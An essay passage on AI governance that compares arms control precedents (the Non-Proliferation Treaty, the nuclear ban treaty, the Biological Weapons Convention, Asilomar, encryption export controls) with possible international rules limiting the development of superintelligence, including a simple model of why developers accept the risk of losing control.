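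This success is only partly due to the treaty. IDSA's *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order* points out that American allies in Europe and Asia had less need of their own bombs because the United States had promised to defend them. Countries without the bomb got technology and, in many cases, protection in exchange for their restraint. A rule that restrained only AI followers would need something comparable, perhaps guaranteed access to the leaders' systems for medicine and research. So far, Washington's approach to Chinese developers has mostly been to tighten chip controls.

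Trager recommends a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons. A few countries would be allowed to develop them, which would give those countries a reason to stop others from doing so, and countries that abstained would receive security guarantees. For superintelligence, the same design might mean licensing a few leading laboratories and policing everyone else. That makes sense if the risk lies mainly with followers and the leaders are more careful, but if the risk lies mainly with the leaders, it would authorise the conduct most likely to cause a catastrophe.

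### The complaint of those who kept their promise

Many countries without nuclear weapons think the five have not kept their part of the bargain, and some critics call the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". A group of these countries began a campaign about the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, and NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* says they had high hopes for the 2015 conference that reviewed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conference failed, and two years later 122 states backed a new treaty that outlaws nuclear weapons for everyone.

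By late 2025, 99 countries, just over half of those eligible, had signed or ratified the nuclear prohibition treaty, according to *One Year In*, written for the campaign group ICAN (Sanders-Zakre and Shelden 2026). No country with nuclear weapons is among them. The treaty's terms are the same for every country, but in practice it binds only those that had already given up the bomb. Its supporters hope it will strengthen the stigma against nuclear weapons, as the petitions and UN resolutions of the 1950s did, but the nuclear powers have so far continued to add warheads or modernise them.

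The 2026 review conference also failed. After four weeks of talks in New York, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on May 22 that he would not put forward the final document because there was no consensus. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Negotiators had already removed any mention of North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February.

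The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Such disputes are a fair explanation of the deadlocks, but each one involved a nuclear power that no inspector or court could force to give way.

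Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", but the treaty still binds its members whether or not they agree on a document every few years. The greater danger is probably that governments will compare North Korea, which left the treaty and acquired the bomb, with Iran, which stayed and had its nuclear sites attacked. Iran was not simply a compliant member, since the international inspectorate's board had found that it had broken its obligations. An AI rule that restrained followers while the leaders carried on would face the same kind of resentment, and followers would find out in much less than fifty years whether the leaders had kept their promises.

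### The same rule for everyone

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, exempts no member from its ban on developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had already renounced them in 1969, so in this case one of the strongest countries restrained itself first.

The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. The convention had no inspectors who could have found the programme earlier.

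Trager argues that the biological weapons convention has no inspectors because powerful countries thought germs less effective than the arms they already had, and so worried less about cheating. The later convention on chemical weapons provides for monitoring because armies considered gas more useful on the battlefield. Governments have therefore demanded proof of compliance where cheating seemed worthwhile. Hardly anything would tempt a government to cheat more than a superintelligence it expected to control, so a convention on superintelligence without inspectors would be unlikely to hold.

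Trager still thinks the biological convention has done a lot of good. As of 2022, only Syria had recently claimed to have such weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. He acknowledges that nobody can know what countries would have built without the convention. One large violation can occur despite the stigma. That is tolerable when the violator's weapons stay in storage, but it would not be if one secret project were enough to produce an AI system that nobody could stop.

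The nuclear and biological records suggest that equality matters less to compliance than people on either side tend to assume. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is unequal but has inspectors, has restrained most of its members. The Biological Weapons Convention sets the same rules for every member but has no inspectors, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from running a secret weapons program. Equality seems to matter more for legitimacy, since half the world's governments drafted a rival to the nuclear treaty and the biological convention has prompted no similar effort.

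### Scientists who stopped first

In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. The group included people who had invented the technique and would have been first to profit from it. As far as anyone knows, other laboratories complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, and relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than feared.

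Asilomar is the closest precedent for leading AI laboratories restraining themselves, and unusually, the scientists acted before anyone had been hurt. But restraint was easier for them. The field was small, everyone depended on a few public funders, the pause lasted months, and nobody had to give up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A researcher who ignored the request to pause would have lost the respect of people who reviewed his papers and grant applications, whereas an AI company that stops can expect its rivals to hire its engineers and take its customers.

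The scientists' restraint also did not extend beyond their own community. They kept biological warfare off the agenda, and the Soviet weapons programme later used the new methods of genetic engineering. Similarly, self-restraint by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might influence other companies that share their staff and investors, but it would do little to restrain a secret state project.

Treaties between governments reach companies only indirectly. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, the nonproliferation scholars Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) describe frontier laboratories as powerful actors that can change global security faster than states can design rules. So binding the laboratories would probably require both the professional pressure that worked at Asilomar and domestic laws that implement a treaty.

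### Uranium, chips and software

Inspectors can track enriched uranium and plutonium, and the amount a bomb needs does not shrink every year. A fixed level of AI capability, however, keeps getting cheaper to reach. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years.

Encryption is a closer precedent for open-weight models in one respect, because software, like a model's weights, is easy to copy. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and a change of government policy eventually ended most of the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. The precedent is a weaker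 guide to the stakes, since encryption could not help anyone start a pandemic.

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but only at the frontier, where developers need vast numbers of them. Toner thinks that built-in chip features might help verify an agreement between the United States and China, with much more engineering. The kind of inspection that governments developed to restrain weak countries is therefore better suited to the strongest AI developers than to weaker ones.

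### A weapon that could destroy its owner

A country that uses nuclear weapons against an enemy without them may suffer no physical harm, so the taboo has to hold even when breaking it would serve that country's military interest. An uncontrollable superintelligence, by contrast, would endanger whoever built it. If biological weapons were relatively easy to renounce because they seemed of little use, it ought to be easier still to renounce a machine that kills its owner.

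But nobody expects to be the one who loses control. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer values a superintelligence it can control at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a world in which nobody builds superintelligence at 0.8. If p is its estimate of the chance of losing control, going ahead is worth 1 − p, so it goes ahead whenever p is below 20%. If it expects a rival to build one anyway, holding back is worth less, and at a value of 0.5 it would accept any risk below 50%. The developer's calculation also leaves out the billions of people who would bear the risk without having chosen it.

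Self-interest will therefore hold the leaders back only if they believe that p is high and that their rivals will stop too. Agreement on p is hard to reach because no event has shown the danger of superintelligence as Hiroshima showed the danger of the atomic bomb. People saw photographs of what the bomb had done, and the taboo against using it grew over the following decades. A superintelligence that nobody could stop would leave no time for a taboo to grow afterward. The taboo would have to form from smaller evidence, such as July's attack on Hugging Face, or from a demonstration convincing enough that a laboratory's own engineers stopped believing they would be the exception.
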